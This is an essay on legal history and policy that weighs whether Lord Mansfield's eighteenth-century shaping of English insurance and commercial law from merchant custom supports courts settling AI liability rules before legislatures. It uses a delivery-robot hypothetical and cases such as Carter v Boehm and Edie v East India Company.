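# Lord Mansfield's commercial law as a precedent for courts setting AI liability rules before legislatures

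## The argument from Mansfield to AI liability

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system injures someone and no statute settles who pays, a judge still has to decide the injured person's claim. English insurance law offers a historical reason to think courts can build a lasting rule out of such decisions. As Chief Justice of the Court of King's Bench from 1756 to 1788, Lord Mansfield turned merchants' practices and scattered earlier rulings into a body of insurance law, and courts still cite his decisions. If his court could do that for ships and cargoes, perhaps modern courts can do it for harm from AI, and sooner than legislatures.

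Nobody appears to have published this argument in full. The version below is reconstructed from claims that judges, historians and liability scholars have made separately.

### Mansfield and the law he inherited

Mansfield was born William Murray, into a large and rather poor Scottish noble family. He entered Parliament and became Solicitor General in 1742 and Attorney General in 1754. Two years later he went straight from politics to the head of the King's Bench, the principal court of common law. He was still sitting regularly in cabinet in 1760, and he drafted statutes as well as judgments, according to a London Review of Books review of Norman Poser's biography. His court was therefore closer to government than a modern court is.

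The law he took over served traders badly. Merchants had customs of their own, meaning practices that they regularly followed and expected each other to follow; lawyers call these customs the law merchant when courts enforce them. But a trader who relied on a custom in a common-law court had to prove it to the jury as a fact, and the next jury was free to find differently. Gageler and Winkelmann, in *Hale and Mansfield* (2026), call the results "predictably unpredictable". (Stephen Gageler is Chief Justice of Australia and Helen Winkelmann is Chief Justice of New Zealand.)

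Insurance had hardly any case law before Mansfield. Vance (1908), in *The Early History of Insurance Law*, put the number of reported insurance cases at no more than about sixty and found none that clearly established a major principle. As late as 1746, it was uncertain whether people who insured a ship needed a stake in its safety or could simply bet on its sinking.

### The legal terms, applied to one accident

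In a hypothetical case, a grocery chain delivers orders with small robots that travel on the pavement. An AI system bought from another company steers them. One robot misreads a dropped kerb, swerves, and breaks a pedestrian's hip. The company that built the AI system is its developer, and the grocer, which put it to use, is the deployer. The pedestrian has no contract with either.

If the legislature had passed an act on delivery robots, the judge would apply it. Mansfield's contemporary William Blackstone, in *Of the Laws of England*, distinguished statutes, which he called the written law, from the unwritten or common law, which he identified with general custom. Lawyers today use "common law" to mean the rules that judges make in deciding cases. If no statute applied, the pedestrian would sue under tort law, which is part of the common law. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach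 of contract, for which the injured person can claim damages.

Her most obvious claim is negligence. She would have to show that the grocer or the developer owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a harm it could have foreseen. The standard of care, the level of precaution that negligence law demands, covers how much testing was enough, how fast the robot should have travelled and whether an employee should have been watching it. She can lose even though the robot plainly hit her, if both firms took every reasonable precaution or if nobody can establish why the robot swerved.

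Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm whether or not it was careless, as the common law traditionally required of someone who kept a tiger. The dispute is then more or less limited to whether the robot caused the injury and how bad it was.

Product liability is the liability of makers and sellers for harm from defective products, and it is less strict than people often suppose. A robot has a manufacturing defect if a worker fitted its sensor badly, and a design defect if every robot of that model misreads dropped kerbs. For some decades, American courts could impose strict liability for both. The Third Restatement of Torts, which the American Law Institute published in 1998 as guidance for judges, moved design defects to a test that weighs a product's risks against its usefulness. *How Should AI Liability Work*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes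 this test as closer to negligence. The change matters for AI because every copy of a piece of software is alike, so most faults in it will presumably count as design defects.

How the judge's decision affects the next pedestrian depends on stare decisis, under which courts follow earlier decisions and must follow those of higher courts in the same system. A trial judgment generally binds only the parties. An appeal court's ruling binds the courts below it but not courts elsewhere, so a judge in Texas or London would be free to disagree with a decision on the robot by California's highest court.

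### The premises

With these terms in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. In 1756 English insurance law was thin, and Parliament had not supplied the missing rules.
2. Within a few decades Mansfield's court made general rules out of merchant custom and earlier decisions.
3. Those rules lasted.
4. The common-law method explains this success, and special features of insurance or of the period do not.
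5. Disputes about AI give courts similar materials to work with.
6. Legislatures will be slower than courts to settle who pays for harm from AI.

Conclusion: courts can settle AI liability before legislatures do, and durably.

Vance's count of cases supports the first half of premise 1, but Vance's own evidence shows that the half about Parliament is too strong. In 1601 Parliament created a court for insurance disputes, though it could hear only cases on London policies covering goods and fell out of use within a century. In 1746 Parliament banned policies taken out by people with no stake in the thing insured. It had still enacted nothing like a general body of insurance rules. Rawlings (2016), in *Bubbles, Taxes, and Interests*, goes further and argues that the usual picture of a judge drawing law from merchants understates the roles of both Parliament and the merchants. Merchants promoted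 some bills and opposed others, and they shaped the law through the way they did business and resolved disputes outside Mansfield's court. If Rawlings is right, the eighteenth century is a weaker example of courts acting in place of a legislature, and perhaps a better example of courts and legislatures working on the same subject at once.

It is much harder to dispute that Mansfield's court made general rules. Irvine (2001) explains in *The Law* that once the court accepted a custom, the custom became binding law and later courts would hear no more evidence on the point. The best-known result is Carter v Boehm (1766), on good faith in insurance. Historians differ over how original Mansfield was. Gageler and Winkelmann quote the legal historian Brian Simpson, who thought Mansfield "no innovator in legal matters" and saw in his work bold restatements of other people's views. Neuberger replied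 in the lecture *A Scotsman caught young* (2024) that a common-law judge should do just that, developing and combining earlier judgments and writings. Simpson's criticism helps the argument for applying Mansfield's example to AI liability, since later judges can repeat a method of synthesis more easily than exceptional originality.

The first two premises are in tension, however. If only sixty or so weak cases existed, earlier decisions cannot have been Mansfield's main material. Vance points instead to juries of merchants and underwriters, the old sea laws of the Continent, and English and foreign treatises. A modern court would need counterparts to these sources as well as a stock of precedents.

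Vance judged in 1908 that Mansfield's doctrines still applied almost without exception. By then, the Marine Insurance Act 1906 had restated the judge-made law of marine insurance as a statute. The act drew on some 2,000 cases, according to *Marine Cargo Insurance*. From 1906, an English judge who applied one of Mansfield's marine insurance rules was usually applying an act of Parliament. Premise 3 as it stands covers both rules that last because courts keep following them and rules that last because a legislature enacts them.

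The history supports the argument about AI only if premise 4 is true, that is, if Mansfield's method caused his success. This premise is the easiest to overlook. The parties to an insurance dispute had chosen to deal with each other, had a written contract, and often belonged to one trade with shared habits. The pedestrian and the grocer have none of this in common. The period was also unusual because one judge presided for 32 years and sat in cabinet for part of that time. If any of these circumstances explains the success, premises 1 to 3 could all be true and still give no reason to expect courts to succeed with AI.

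Scholars disagree about whether AI disputes resemble those that courts already know. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) treats accountability for AI as the kind of question courts have answered for centuries, with negligence and product liability as the basic tools, but grants that systems whose inner workings nobody can follow strain the usual ways of finding fault. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, comes nearest to testing premise 5. She examines the claim that AI is essentially like other technologies since the Industrial Revolution and so needs no special treatment, and observes that AI has not yet displaced liability insurance or traditional doctrines such as foreseeability. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that opaque systems that adapt after release, and that many firms build and operate together, upset the assumptions behind both fault-based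 and strict liability. Both sides have a point in the robot case, because a judge has plenty of law on what a careful operator should foresee but may have very little evidence about why the robot swerved.

The European Union offers evidence both for and against the claim that legislatures are slow. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* records that the EU revised its Product Liability Directive but never adopted a proposed AI Liability Directive. Comparing how quickly courts and legislatures act also requires an endpoint, and a first judgment or a first statute is a poor one.

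### What counts as a settled rule

The endpoint here is a settled rule, meaning one that a jurisdiction's courts follow consistently enough for people to rely on it when they contract, insure and settle claims.

Under this definition, a rule belongs to a jurisdiction, so the United States could have a settled rule on delivery robots in one state and none in the next. The rule must be consistent, which excludes a single large jury award, even a widely reported one. People must also be able to act on the rule without going to court. In the robot case, this would mean that an insurer can price cover for the grocer's fleet, that the grocer and the developer know what risk they are dividing when they sign their contract, and that the pedestrian's lawyer can estimate what her claim is worth before filing it. A private settlement between her and the grocer would not count, since the next victim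 could not rely on it.

A settled rule need not be a good one. If courts consistently held that pedestrians must bear their own losses unless they can prove exactly which line of reasoning in the software failed, insurers and firms could plan around that rule. Mansfield himself put certainty first in commercial cases, holding in 1774, in words that Irvine quotes, that it was "of more consequence that a rule should be certain" than that it should go one way or the other. That view is sensible when the people affected are traders who can adjust their prices, but less obviously so when they are injured pedestrians.

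A rule might be "settled" for five years and then collapse, so the argument's conclusion adds "durably" as a separate claim.

### Can, will and should

People who cite the common law's record on new technology tend to conflate three claims: that courts can act before legislatures do, that they will, and that they should.

The claim that courts can act before legislatures is about the courts' powers and the legal materials they have to work with. In *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, Lavy, Munden and colleagues are confident that English courts can do this. According to A&O Shearman's summary in *AI liability*, they expect courts to adapt existing doctrines step by step, by analogy. Mansfield's record is most useful as evidence for this claim, because it gives at least one example of a court doing something similar.

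The six premises support only half of the forecast that courts will act first. Premise 6 is that legislatures will be slow, but no premise gives a reason to expect that enough victims will sue, refuse to settle, and take their cases to an appeal court. The pedestrian may well accept the grocer's first decent offer, in which case no court makes a rule. David McIlwaine of the law firm Pinsent Masons expects businesses to have built AI firmly into their practices before courts get to consider who is liable. Even a steady flow of judgments may not be enough to set AI liability rules. *Visible to the Court* (2026), a study of American federal opinions, found that courts handled AI piecemeal under existing laws from several fields, and that outcomes depended less on the harm AI had caused than on whether existing statutes recognised that harm.

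The claim that courts should act first is a value judgement, and eighteenth-century history cannot establish it without a further premise about fairness or about who has the right to make such rules. Someone can accept that courts are able to decide the robot case and still want a statute. For example, *Artificial intelligence and civil liability* (Soyer and Tettenborn, 2023) proposes a new regime for some kinds of AI harm.

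### The Chief Justices' version

Gageler and Winkelmann come closest to drawing the lesson for AI from Mansfield, though their version is more modest. Their article, which began as a joint paper to a conference of banking lawyers in August 2025, pairs Mansfield with Sir Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century Chief Justice whom they admire for holding the common law steady through civil war and restoration. They see Mansfield as a judge who recognised that the common law had fallen badly out of touch with the economy around it, and that it could take in ideas from outside, including merchant custom and foreign legal systems. They name AI among the disruptions the common law now faces, and conclude that its existing processes can respond.

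This is a claim about what courts can do. The Chief Justices do not argue that courts will act before Parliament, and some of what they write suggests otherwise. They note that courts have very limited control over which cases come before them. They also think the common law is better placed now than in Mansfield's day, partly because lawyers have a broader education and judges can draw freely on academic writing and foreign decisions, but also because courts are no longer solely responsible for changing the law. Parliament, in their words, now carries the "primary load". In the eighteenth century it met less often and had less institutional competence. Judges still interpret what Parliament enacts, and statutes often borrow ideas from the common law.

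That contrast between the two Parliaments bears on premise 4. If Mansfield had room to build insurance law because Parliament was seldom in a position to do it, then his success depended partly on the period, and modern courts cannot count on the same room. But a legislature that sits for most of the year can still leave a particular question alone, as the European Union did with its AI Liability Directive, and on that question a court may have nearly as much room as Mansfield had.

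## How merchant custom became law in Mansfield's court

Premise 4 credits Mansfield's success to the common-law method, which in commercial cases was a particular courtroom procedure. It moved questions about trade from juries to judges, so that the answers could apply to later cases and not only the one being tried.

### From a merchant's evidence to a rule

Medieval traders took many of their disputes to local courts at fairs and markets, or to the Court of Admiralty. By the eighteenth century, the King's Bench dominated commercial disputes (Samson, *Lord Mansfield and Negotiable Instruments*, 1988). Its rules about custom suited villages better than traders. According to Gageler and Winkelmann, anyone relying on a custom had to show that it dated from time immemorial and was limited to a certain place. London underwriters would have had difficulty meeting this test for a practice they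 had followed for forty years on voyages all over the world.

Judges had relaxed these requirements before Mansfield's time. In *Carter v Downish* (1687) they declared the custom of merchants to be general law of the land, so a trader no longer had to plead it as a special usage. But juries still decided what the custom was on any given point from whatever witnesses the parties brought.

Suppose a ship insured from London to Jamaica calls at Madeira and later sinks. The underwriter, an individual who took on part of the risk by signing his name under the policy, refuses to pay because the policy does not mention Madeira. The shipowner's witnesses testify that ships on this route always call there, and the jury believes them. A year later another jury hears an identical dispute, believes the underwriter's witnesses instead, and finds that no such usage exists. The juries give no reasons, and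 other judges have no legal error to correct because each jury decided a question of fact on the evidence it heard. A merchant insuring the next voyage learns almost nothing from the two verdicts.

Under Mansfield, the same dispute would have begun in much the same way. The shipowner sued, and a single judge, often Mansfield himself, tried the case with a jury at the Guildhall in the City of London. Either party could ask for a special jury, whose members were chosen for rank or knowledge and, in commercial cases, were often merchants. According to Blackstone, an officer of the court listed 48 names, each side struck off twelve, and the jurors came from the remaining 24. Merchants on the jury could check evidence of usage against their own experience of the trade.

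The proceedings after the trial mattered more. If a case depended on a question of law, the trial judge often reserved that question for the full court in Westminster Hall, and the jury gave its verdict subject to the answer. The losing party could also ask the full court for a new trial. Either way, the judges heard argument and gave reasons, which James Burrow, an officer of the court, published. Lawyers in later cases could cite the printed judgment, and nobody needed to call merchants on that point again.

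Samson describes two cases about stolen paper money that illustrate the whole sequence. In one, *Miller v Race* (1758), a thief took a bank note from the mail, and an innkeeper named Miller accepted it in payment without knowing it was stolen. The note's owner stopped payment, and a cashier at the bank refused to pay Miller or give the note back. A special jury found as a fact that people in trade pass bank notes from hand to hand as cash. The full court relied on that finding to hold that someone who takes a bank note honestly and gives value for it has good title, because commerce needed notes to circulate like money.

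In 1781 Mansfield's court heard *Peacock v Rhodes*, a dispute over a stolen bill of exchange (a written order telling one person to pay another). Counsel cited Mansfield's earlier decisions to him, and he began from the proposition that "the law is settled". A jury's finding about traders' habits had become part of a rule that later juries had to apply.

### Carter v Boehm

The most famous insurance case of the period followed the same route to the full court, but its rule had a different origin.

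Roger Carter was in charge of Fort Marlborough, an East India Company trading post on the west coast of Sumatra. Like other Company employees he also traded on his own account, and he later put the value of his goods there at £20,000. In September 1759, with Britain and France at war, he wrote to his brother George in London and asked him to take out insurance against a European enemy's capturing the fort. (Burrow's report swaps the brothers and makes George the governor. Pearson, in *Carter v Boehm*, gives them their proper places.)

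The letter reached George in the middle of April 1760. On 9 May Charles Boehm, a merchant and a director of the Bank of England, signed a policy for £10,000 at a premium of 4 per cent, covering the year from 16 October 1759. By then the fort had fallen. Two French warships had arrived on 1 April, and troops had landed two days later. Since a ship took six to eight months to sail from Sumatra to London, neither George nor Boehm could have known.

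Carter knew several things that he did not tell Boehm. The ship that carried his instructions to George also carried a letter to the Company's secret committee, in which he and a colleague warned that the fort could not hold out against the French and that trying to defend it would end in the "absolute loss of everything". They sent with it a copy of a letter from Alexander Wynch, a Company agent. At the Cape of Good Hope, Wynch had learned from some Frenchmen that their fleet had considered attacking Fort Marlborough towards the end of 1758 but had dropped the plan. The letter to George contained Carter's own fears about the French and the Dutch.

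Boehm refused to pay, claiming that Carter had concealed the weakness of the fort and the likelihood of an attack. The lawsuit began in 1762 and was in Chancery for years while both sides collected evidence. A special jury of merchants at the Guildhall then found for Carter. In April 1766 Boehm's counsel asked the Court of King's Bench for a new trial, arguing "that circumstances were not sufficiently disclosed". Burrow noted that four other lawsuits depended on the court's answer.

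Mansfield started with the general rule, in a passage that *The History of Insurance* reprints. "Insurance is a contract upon speculation", he said, and usually only the insured knows the facts needed to calculate the odds, so the underwriter has to trust his account. If the insured keeps back a fact that would change the underwriter's estimate, even by mistake, the policy is void, because "the risk run is really different from the risk ..." when the parties made their agreement. The duty binds underwriters too. One who insures a ship he privately knows has arrived safely must return the premium. Mansfield based these rules on good faith, which he said applied to every kind of contract. Later lawyers called the insurance version utmost good faith.

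The rule had limits, and Carter won because of them. The judgment, as quoted in *Carter v Boehm*, lets the insured be "innocently silent" about anything the underwriter already knows, ought to know, takes it on himself to know, or waives being told. Either party may also keep quiet about matters both can judge for themselves, which for Mansfield included the difficulty of a voyage, the seasons and political dangers. An underwriter who wants to know more about these has to ask.

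Mansfield then answered Boehm's objections one at a time. Boehm objected that Carter had not disclosed the fort's weakness, but an uncontradicted deposition showed that the Company had built it to resist local people, not European armies. Most people familiar with Indian affairs knew roughly its condition, and Boehm could have found out by asking. An underwriter in London in May 1760 could also judge the chance of an attack better than a governor in Sumatra the previous September, since he could learn how the war was going in Europe and which ships each side had sent east. Wynch's letter described a plan that the French had abandoned before the insured year began. Carter's worries about what the French or Dutch might do next were speculation, which he had no duty to share. The court therefore found no concealment that could overturn the merchants' verdict, and it unanimously refused a new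 trial.

Mansfield also thought that Boehm was trying to use a rule against fraud to commit fraud himself. Boehm knew that the governor must be well informed about his own fort and must have some reason to fear its capture, yet he signed the policy without asking any questions. If he could refuse to pay because of facts he had never asked about, underwriters could collect premiums on policies they knew to be worthless and reveal the defect only when someone claimed.

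The broker who had arranged the policy said under cross-examination that he did not believe Boehm would have taken on the insurance if he had seen Carter's two letters. Mansfield valued expert evidence, but he told the court to disregard this testimony as opinion formed after the event. The broker was guessing what one underwriter would have done with information he never had, rather than describing what underwriters regularly did, and he made the guess when everyone knew that the fort had fallen. Mansfield remarked of policies on forts, "I never saw one before", so there can hardly have been a usage for the broker to cite.

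Pearson doubts that Mansfield gave enough weight to the intelligence Carter received. Wynch's letter alarmed Governor Carter and his council enough that they ordered a defence plan, new signals for shipping and a report on military supplies. Within weeks, Carter was asking for insurance. But Pearson also finds plenty of evidence that people in London had known for years how weak the Company's posts in Sumatra were.

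The policy was also unusual, which matters more for the AI argument. It insured against the fall of the fort without requiring Carter to show what goods he had lost, so on its face it was a bet. It lacked the terms on salvage and changes in risk that London's fire insurance companies normally used, and no British fire office then insured property outside the British Isles. Pearson thinks Mansfield probably meant to push private underwriters towards the companies' more careful habits. If so, he used the best-known rule in insurance law to improve how underwriters like Boehm behaved, rather than to record their existing practice.

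### Edie v East India Company

Five years before *Carter v Boehm*, Mansfield had faced the more basic question of what a court should do when merchants testify to a practice on a point that earlier judges have already decided. *Edie v East India Company* (1761) concerned a bill of exchange that Colonel Clive had drawn on the Company, payable to a Mr Campbell "or order", which meant that Campbell could direct the Company to pay someone else. Campbell endorsed the bill to a Mr Ogilby, signing it over on the back, but left out the words "or order". Ogilby endorsed it to the plaintiffs and went bankrupt. The plaintiffs could collect from the Company only if Ogilby had been able to pass the bill on without those two words.

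At the trial Mansfield let merchants testify about the usage. A cashier of the Bank of England said that the Bank usually refused to discount a bill (buy it for slightly less than its face value) for a third party if the words were missing. The jury accepted this evidence and found against the plaintiffs, who asked for a new trial. After reviewing the earlier cases, Mansfield concluded that he had made a mistake. Previous courts had held that a bill that was negotiable when first drawn (its holder could transfer the right to payment) stayed negotiable even if a later endorsement omitted the words. Because the custom of merchants was part of the law of England and the law on this point was settled, "no evidence in contradiction to it ought to have been admitted". The court ordered a new trial.

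Custom changes from a fact into a rule once judges have settled a point, and a merchant's testimony against that rule is then inadmissible, even if it is true. The cashier presumably described the Bank's practice accurately, and a court that only wanted to know how careful bankers behaved in 1761 would have listened to him. Mansfield preferred the older rule because traders could look it up.

That choice made the law more predictable but slower to follow changes in trade. This drawback was limited because a decision ruled out evidence of custom only on the point it had settled. In 1817 the Supreme Court of South Carolina considered a case in which a trial judge had excluded evidence of a usage. One of its judges read *Edie* as excluding such evidence only because earlier courts had already decided the question, and he had no doubt that Mansfield would otherwise have admitted it. The court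 ordered a new trial at which the witnesses could be heard. Merchants therefore still had a role where judges had not yet ruled, even half a century after Mansfield had begun turning custom into law.

### What Mansfield learned outside the courtroom

Mansfield learned about trade from specialists he consulted himself, as well as from witnesses and jurors. *Lewis v Rucker* (1761) was about how much an underwriter owed on a cargo of sugar that seawater had damaged. The underwriter owed a proportion of the value written in the policy, regardless of how the market had moved since the voyage began. If sound sugar would have sold for £20 at the port of delivery and the damaged sugar fetched £15, the underwriter paid a quarter of that value. Mansfield told the parties that before giving judgment he had "conversed with gentlemen of experience in adjustments", the people who worked out insurance losses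 for a living.

Mansfield learned about commercial practice from people in the trade in more than one case. In *Glover v Black* (1763), he learned from people experienced in insurance that they always named a certain kind of interest in the policy when they meant to insure it. This was evidence of a regular practice, which the broker in *Carter v Boehm* could not supply. Mansfield also paid attention to how his rulings were received. In 1779 he ordered a retrial after hearing that people in the City were dissatisfied with a verdict.

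Samson calls this use of private knowledge daring, and it was efficient. It was also hard on the losing party, who could not cross-examine the men Mansfield had consulted or find out which side of the market they worked on. If a modern judge privately consulted software engineers before deciding who should pay for the pedestrian's broken hip, the losing party would have a good ground of appeal. Courts today have to get such knowledge from expert witnesses, who are usually paid by one side.

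### Did the rules come from custom?

The usual account, that merchants supplied the rules and Mansfield gave them legal force, fits *Miller v Race* fairly well but not *Carter v Boehm*. In *Carter*, the merchants on the jury decided who should win, but the disclosure rule came from a general principle of good faith. In *Edie*, the court followed a rule from earlier cases over evidence of merchant custom.

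*Grant v Vaughan* (1764) is even harder to reconcile with it. A London merchant named Vaughan gave a ship's master an order on his banker, payable to the master or to "bearer" (whoever presented it). The master lost it, and the finder used it to buy tea in Grant's shop. When Grant sued Vaughan for the money, a special jury of merchants found against him because they did not know of bills of exchange drawn in that form. Mansfield held that the jury's finding about the practice of its own trade did not affect the law. An act of 1704 had put promissory notes (written promises to pay) on the same footing as bills of exchange, and notes payable to bearer were common and valid. He added that "the interests of commerce" required Grant to be able to recover. The court ordered a new trial under a rule that came from the statute and from Mansfield's view of what trade needed.

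Mansfield also borrowed from abroad. He thought law students should read Roman law, the laws of France and Scotland, and the natural-law writers Grotius and Pufendorf. For *Goss v Withers* (1758), a marine insurance case, he investigated the practice of the Court of Admiralty, whose lawyers had trained in Roman law, and consulted Sir George Lee, who had searched that court's books. In *Anthon v Fisher* (1782), a case about ransom for captured ships, he looked at the French marine ordinance himself, then asked lawyers trained in Roman law to argue the case because "we can have no light from our own law".

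Historians have also questioned whether merchants had common customs for a judge to adopt. Kadens argues in *The Medieval Law Merchant* that no uniform law made by and for traders ever existed across Europe. In medieval England, "law merchant" mostly referred to procedure in certain courts, and any substantive rules could vary from one fair to another. The idea of a universal merchant law came largely from early seventeenth-century English polemicists such as Gerard Malynes, who was arguing that commercial disputes belonged in courts like the Admiralty. Mansfield later "seized on" the idea, in Kadens's phrase, to bring commercial practice into the common law.

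Her criticism is probably less damaging to Mansfield's insurance law than to the general theory. Most of her evidence is medieval, and she is most sceptical about the sale of goods. She allows that if any merchant practices were widely shared, they concerned bills, insurance, banking, shipping and the like, which were the main subjects of Mansfield's commercial cases. Still, *Edie* and *Grant* suggest that eighteenth-century practice could be inconsistent even in these areas. The Bank of England treated an endorsement without "or order" as defective when the courts did not, and the merchants in *Grant* had never come across a kind of bill that at least one London merchant was using.

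The legal historian John Baker reaches a similar conclusion from English court records. Dyble (2025), in *The Twentieth-Century Origins of the Medieval Lex Mercatoria Thesis*, summarises Baker as arguing that Mansfield's so-called incorporation of the law merchant only made legal rules out of principles that judges had previously left to the common sense of juries. Dyble adds that Mansfield described commercial law as a universal law of nature partly to justify his own reforms, which drew on his study of foreign maritime law. If Baker is right, Mansfield changed who decided commercial questions and how consistently they were decided more than he changed the decisions themselves.

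In the disagreement between Simpson and Neuberger over Mansfield's originality, the cases offer some support for Simpson's view that he was no innovator. On stolen notes and lost bills, Mansfield could follow decisions by Lord Chancellor Hardwicke in 1749 and Chief Justice Holt in 1699, and *Edie* rested openly on precedent. Special juries, which people sometimes count among his inventions, had already sat in commercial cases for some time, and Parliament had given them a statutory basis in 1730.

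Neuberger sees no fault in this and adds that Mansfield respected earlier decisions at least when they "established a rational principle". The Chief Justices place his originality in making special juries less necessary. He absorbed what merchants could teach him and put it into judgments, and the use of such juries declined after his time.

Both sides can be right, since a judge can borrow all of his material and still be the first to make a usable body of law out of it. But premise 2 needs rewording, because Mansfield's court made general rules out of merchant custom, earlier decisions, statutes, foreign law and its own view of what commerce required, in proportions that varied from case to case. Mansfield did not wait for perfect agreement among merchants, so a modern court setting AI liability rules would not have to wait until every developer and deployer followed the same safety practices.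 But a judge who chooses between practices, or invents a better one, can no longer defend the rule by saying that the people bound by it had already accepted it.

### What the procedure needed

Mansfield's court could not have worked in this way without a supply of similar disputes. Samson examined his trial notebooks, which record 691 commercial cases, including 167 on bills of exchange and 292 on promissory notes. Cases on promissory notes alone rose from seven in 1756–60 to 61 in 1766–70. After the full court announced a rule, the judges were therefore likely to see it applied to new facts within a year or two, and could confirm or refine it. Samson also finds that the share of cases going on to the full court fell as the number of trials grew, and credits this to the clarity of Mansfield's decisions. That is plausible, although many suits on promissory notes must have been simple debt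 claims with nothing to appeal. *Carter v Boehm* shows that a one-off dispute can also produce an important rule, but the court did this by stating a principle broad enough to cover ordinary insurance policies, which then came before the courts in large numbers.

The procedure also depended on juries who understood the trade. Mansfield overruled merchant juries when he thought them wrong on the law, but he relied on them to know what a policy ordinarily meant, what traders could be expected to find out for themselves, and whether a witness was describing a real practice. One argument in *Carter v Boehm* was that every merchant on the London exchange knew the fort was weak, which was much easier to put to a jury of merchants than to jurors unfamiliar with the City. Only a fairly old and fairly open trade can provide such jurors.

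It also mattered that the cases came to one central court. The judge who had presided at the Guildhall reported the evidence to his colleagues at Westminster and joined in their decision, so the people making the rule knew how the trial had gone. Mansfield led both stages of most of the important cases. If separate courts in London, Bristol and Liverpool had each settled the customs of their own port, merchants might have had predictable rules that differed from port to port. A court could also compel people to obey. Writing about an earlier period, Kadens (2004) argues in *Order within Law, Variety within Custom* that merchant customs might not have regulated commerce successfully without public power behind them.

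Lastly, the court had to publish its reasons. In 1754, shortly before Mansfield's appointment, the House of Lords dismissed the action in the insurance case *Fitzgerald v Pole* in three lines, without giving reasons. *In the beginning is the market, in the end it is the law* (Mance, 2015) uses the case to show how little could be learned from earlier decisions. It quotes James Park, who wrote in his 1787 treatise on marine insurance that before Mansfield it was "almost impossible" to tell from the reports why a court had decided as it did. Within fifteen years of *Fitzgerald*, Blackstone said that the new decisions, properly collected, would make a very complete chapter in a code of commercial law.

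Mance, then a judge of the UK Supreme Court, points out that insurers can still lack this kind of guidance because many of their disputes go to private arbitrators, whose awards are in principle confidential. In the early 1990s he was counsel in an arbitration over the words "actually paid" in a reinsurance contract, by which one insurer covers another. The arbitrators decided what the words meant, and some news of the result got out, but the rest of the market could not treat the point as settled until the House of Lords gave a public judgment in a different case several years later.

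## Precedent and durability: which rules lasted and why

Published reasons gave later judges something to follow but did not settle how strictly they had to follow it. By 1900, English judges held a much stricter view of precedent than Mansfield had, which helps explain why some of his rules outlived him.

### What precedent meant to Mansfield

*Jones v Randall* (1774) concerned a bet on whether the House of Lords would reverse a Court of Chancery decree. Mansfield said that English law "would be a strange science indeed" if judges relied only on precedents. In his view, the law consists of principles, which precedents illustrate and give "a fixed certainty". According to Leggatt's *Precedent in English Law* (2024), he said much the same in 1777 and 1783. In a second report of *Jones v Randall*, quoted in Arvind and Burset's *Partisan Legal Traditions in the Age of Camden and Mansfield* (2024),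 he said that precedents were evidence of the law but not the law itself, let alone all of it.

Suppose earlier courts had excused one underwriter from paying because the shipowner hid a leak, and another because the shipowner hid a report that the ship was overdue. Now a shipowner hides that his captain is a drunk. A judge who relied only on precedents would look for a case about drunken captains. Mansfield would ask why the earlier underwriters had won. He would conclude that they had run a different risk from the one they agreed to, and apply that reason to the captain. He could also reject an earlier decision that did not fit the principle behind the rest.

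Freedom of this kind can leave traders guessing, and Mansfield thought traders needed certainty more than anyone. In *Milles v Fletcher* (1779), which Gageler and Winkelmann cite, he called certainty the "great object in every branch of the law", and especially in mercantile law. In *Vallejo v Wheeler*, decided in the same year as *Jones v Randall*, he said that it mattered more for a rule to be certain than for it to go one way or the other, because people who speculate in trade then know where they stand.

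While a question was open, Mansfield looked for the principle. Once courts had answered it and traders relied on the answer, he usually kept that answer, as he did in *Edie v East India Company* when he preferred the older cases to the evidence of the Bank's cashier. But he did not think a rule should continue to apply after its reasons had gone. In a case of 1782 that Arvind and Burset found among his papers, he observed that general rules suit the ordinary state of things when judges make them, but that later "New Manners arise", and with them cases that fall within the words of the rule but outside its reason.

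### The stricter rule that came later

In 1833 Baron Parke could still say that courts need not follow precedents founded on plainly mistaken principles. By 1898 the House of Lords no longer allowed this exception for its own decisions. It confirmed in *London Tramways v London County Council* that it had to follow them even if lawyers generally thought them wrong. Lord Halsbury accepted that this might occasionally cause hardship, but he preferred that to the "disastrous inconvenience" of letting litigants reargue every question. Until 1966 only Parliament could correct a mistake by the House.

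Leggatt gives two main causes. The first was court reform. Before 1830 the common-law courts had no coherent system of appeals, and as late as 1844 peers with no legal training tried to vote on an appeal in the House of Lords. Parliament then built a proper hierarchy, and it made sense for each court to follow the one above. The second was the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who ridiculed the idea that judges find the common law in custom and insisted that they make it, much as Parliament makes statutes. On Bentham's view a judgment lays down a rule, so a later judge has less excuse for treating it as mere evidence of a deeper principle.

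Scholars disagree about how new binding precedent was. Neil Duxbury argues that English stare decisis began in the eighteenth century and hardened in the later nineteenth, while Waddams objects that the idea and language of binding precedent are much older. Both views are consistent with Mansfield having had more freedom to depart from earlier cases than a judge had in 1898. The stricter doctrine of precedent that developed after he made his rules later protected them.

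The argument about AI draws on both periods because it depends on courts being free to make new rules and on their successors keeping them. A trial judge in the delivery robot case has much less freedom than Mansfield had, because higher courts have been deciding negligence cases for generations. A supreme court that can overrule its own decisions has freedom closer to his, but later judges on that court can also overrule the rules it makes.

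### What became of four rules

Mansfield's commercial rules had very different careers, as four of them show.

| Rule | Decision of Mansfield's court | What happened later | Position in the UK today |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parties to an insurance contract must be open about facts that bear on the risk (utmost good faith) | *Carter v Boehm* (1766) | Parliament codified the rule in 1906 and reformed it in 2012 and 2015 | Survives in business insurance, with milder remedies |
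| The insured must comply exactly with an insurance warranty or lose cover | *De Hahn v Hartley* (1786) | Parliament codified the rule in 1906 and replaced it in 2015 | A breach normally suspends cover until the insured puts it right |
| Insurance compensates for a real loss, so the insured needs a stake in the thing insured (indemnity and insurable interest) | *Le Cras v Hughes* (1782), among others | The House of Lords took a narrower view of the stake in 1806, and Parliament codified the rule in 1906 | Survives |
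| A merchant's written promise binds him even if he gets nothing in return | *Pillans v van Mierop* (1765) | The House of Lords rejected the rule in 1778 | Not the law |

**Utmost good faith.** The Marine Insurance Act 1906 required the insured to disclose every material circumstance he knew or ought to have known. If he failed, the insurer could avoid the policy, treating it as if it had never existed and refusing every claim. The Insurance Act 2015 kept a duty of disclosure for businesses, now called the duty of fair presentation. But according to a commentary on the legal database i-law, avoidance is no longer the only remedy, and the insurer's options depend on what it would have done had it known the full facts.

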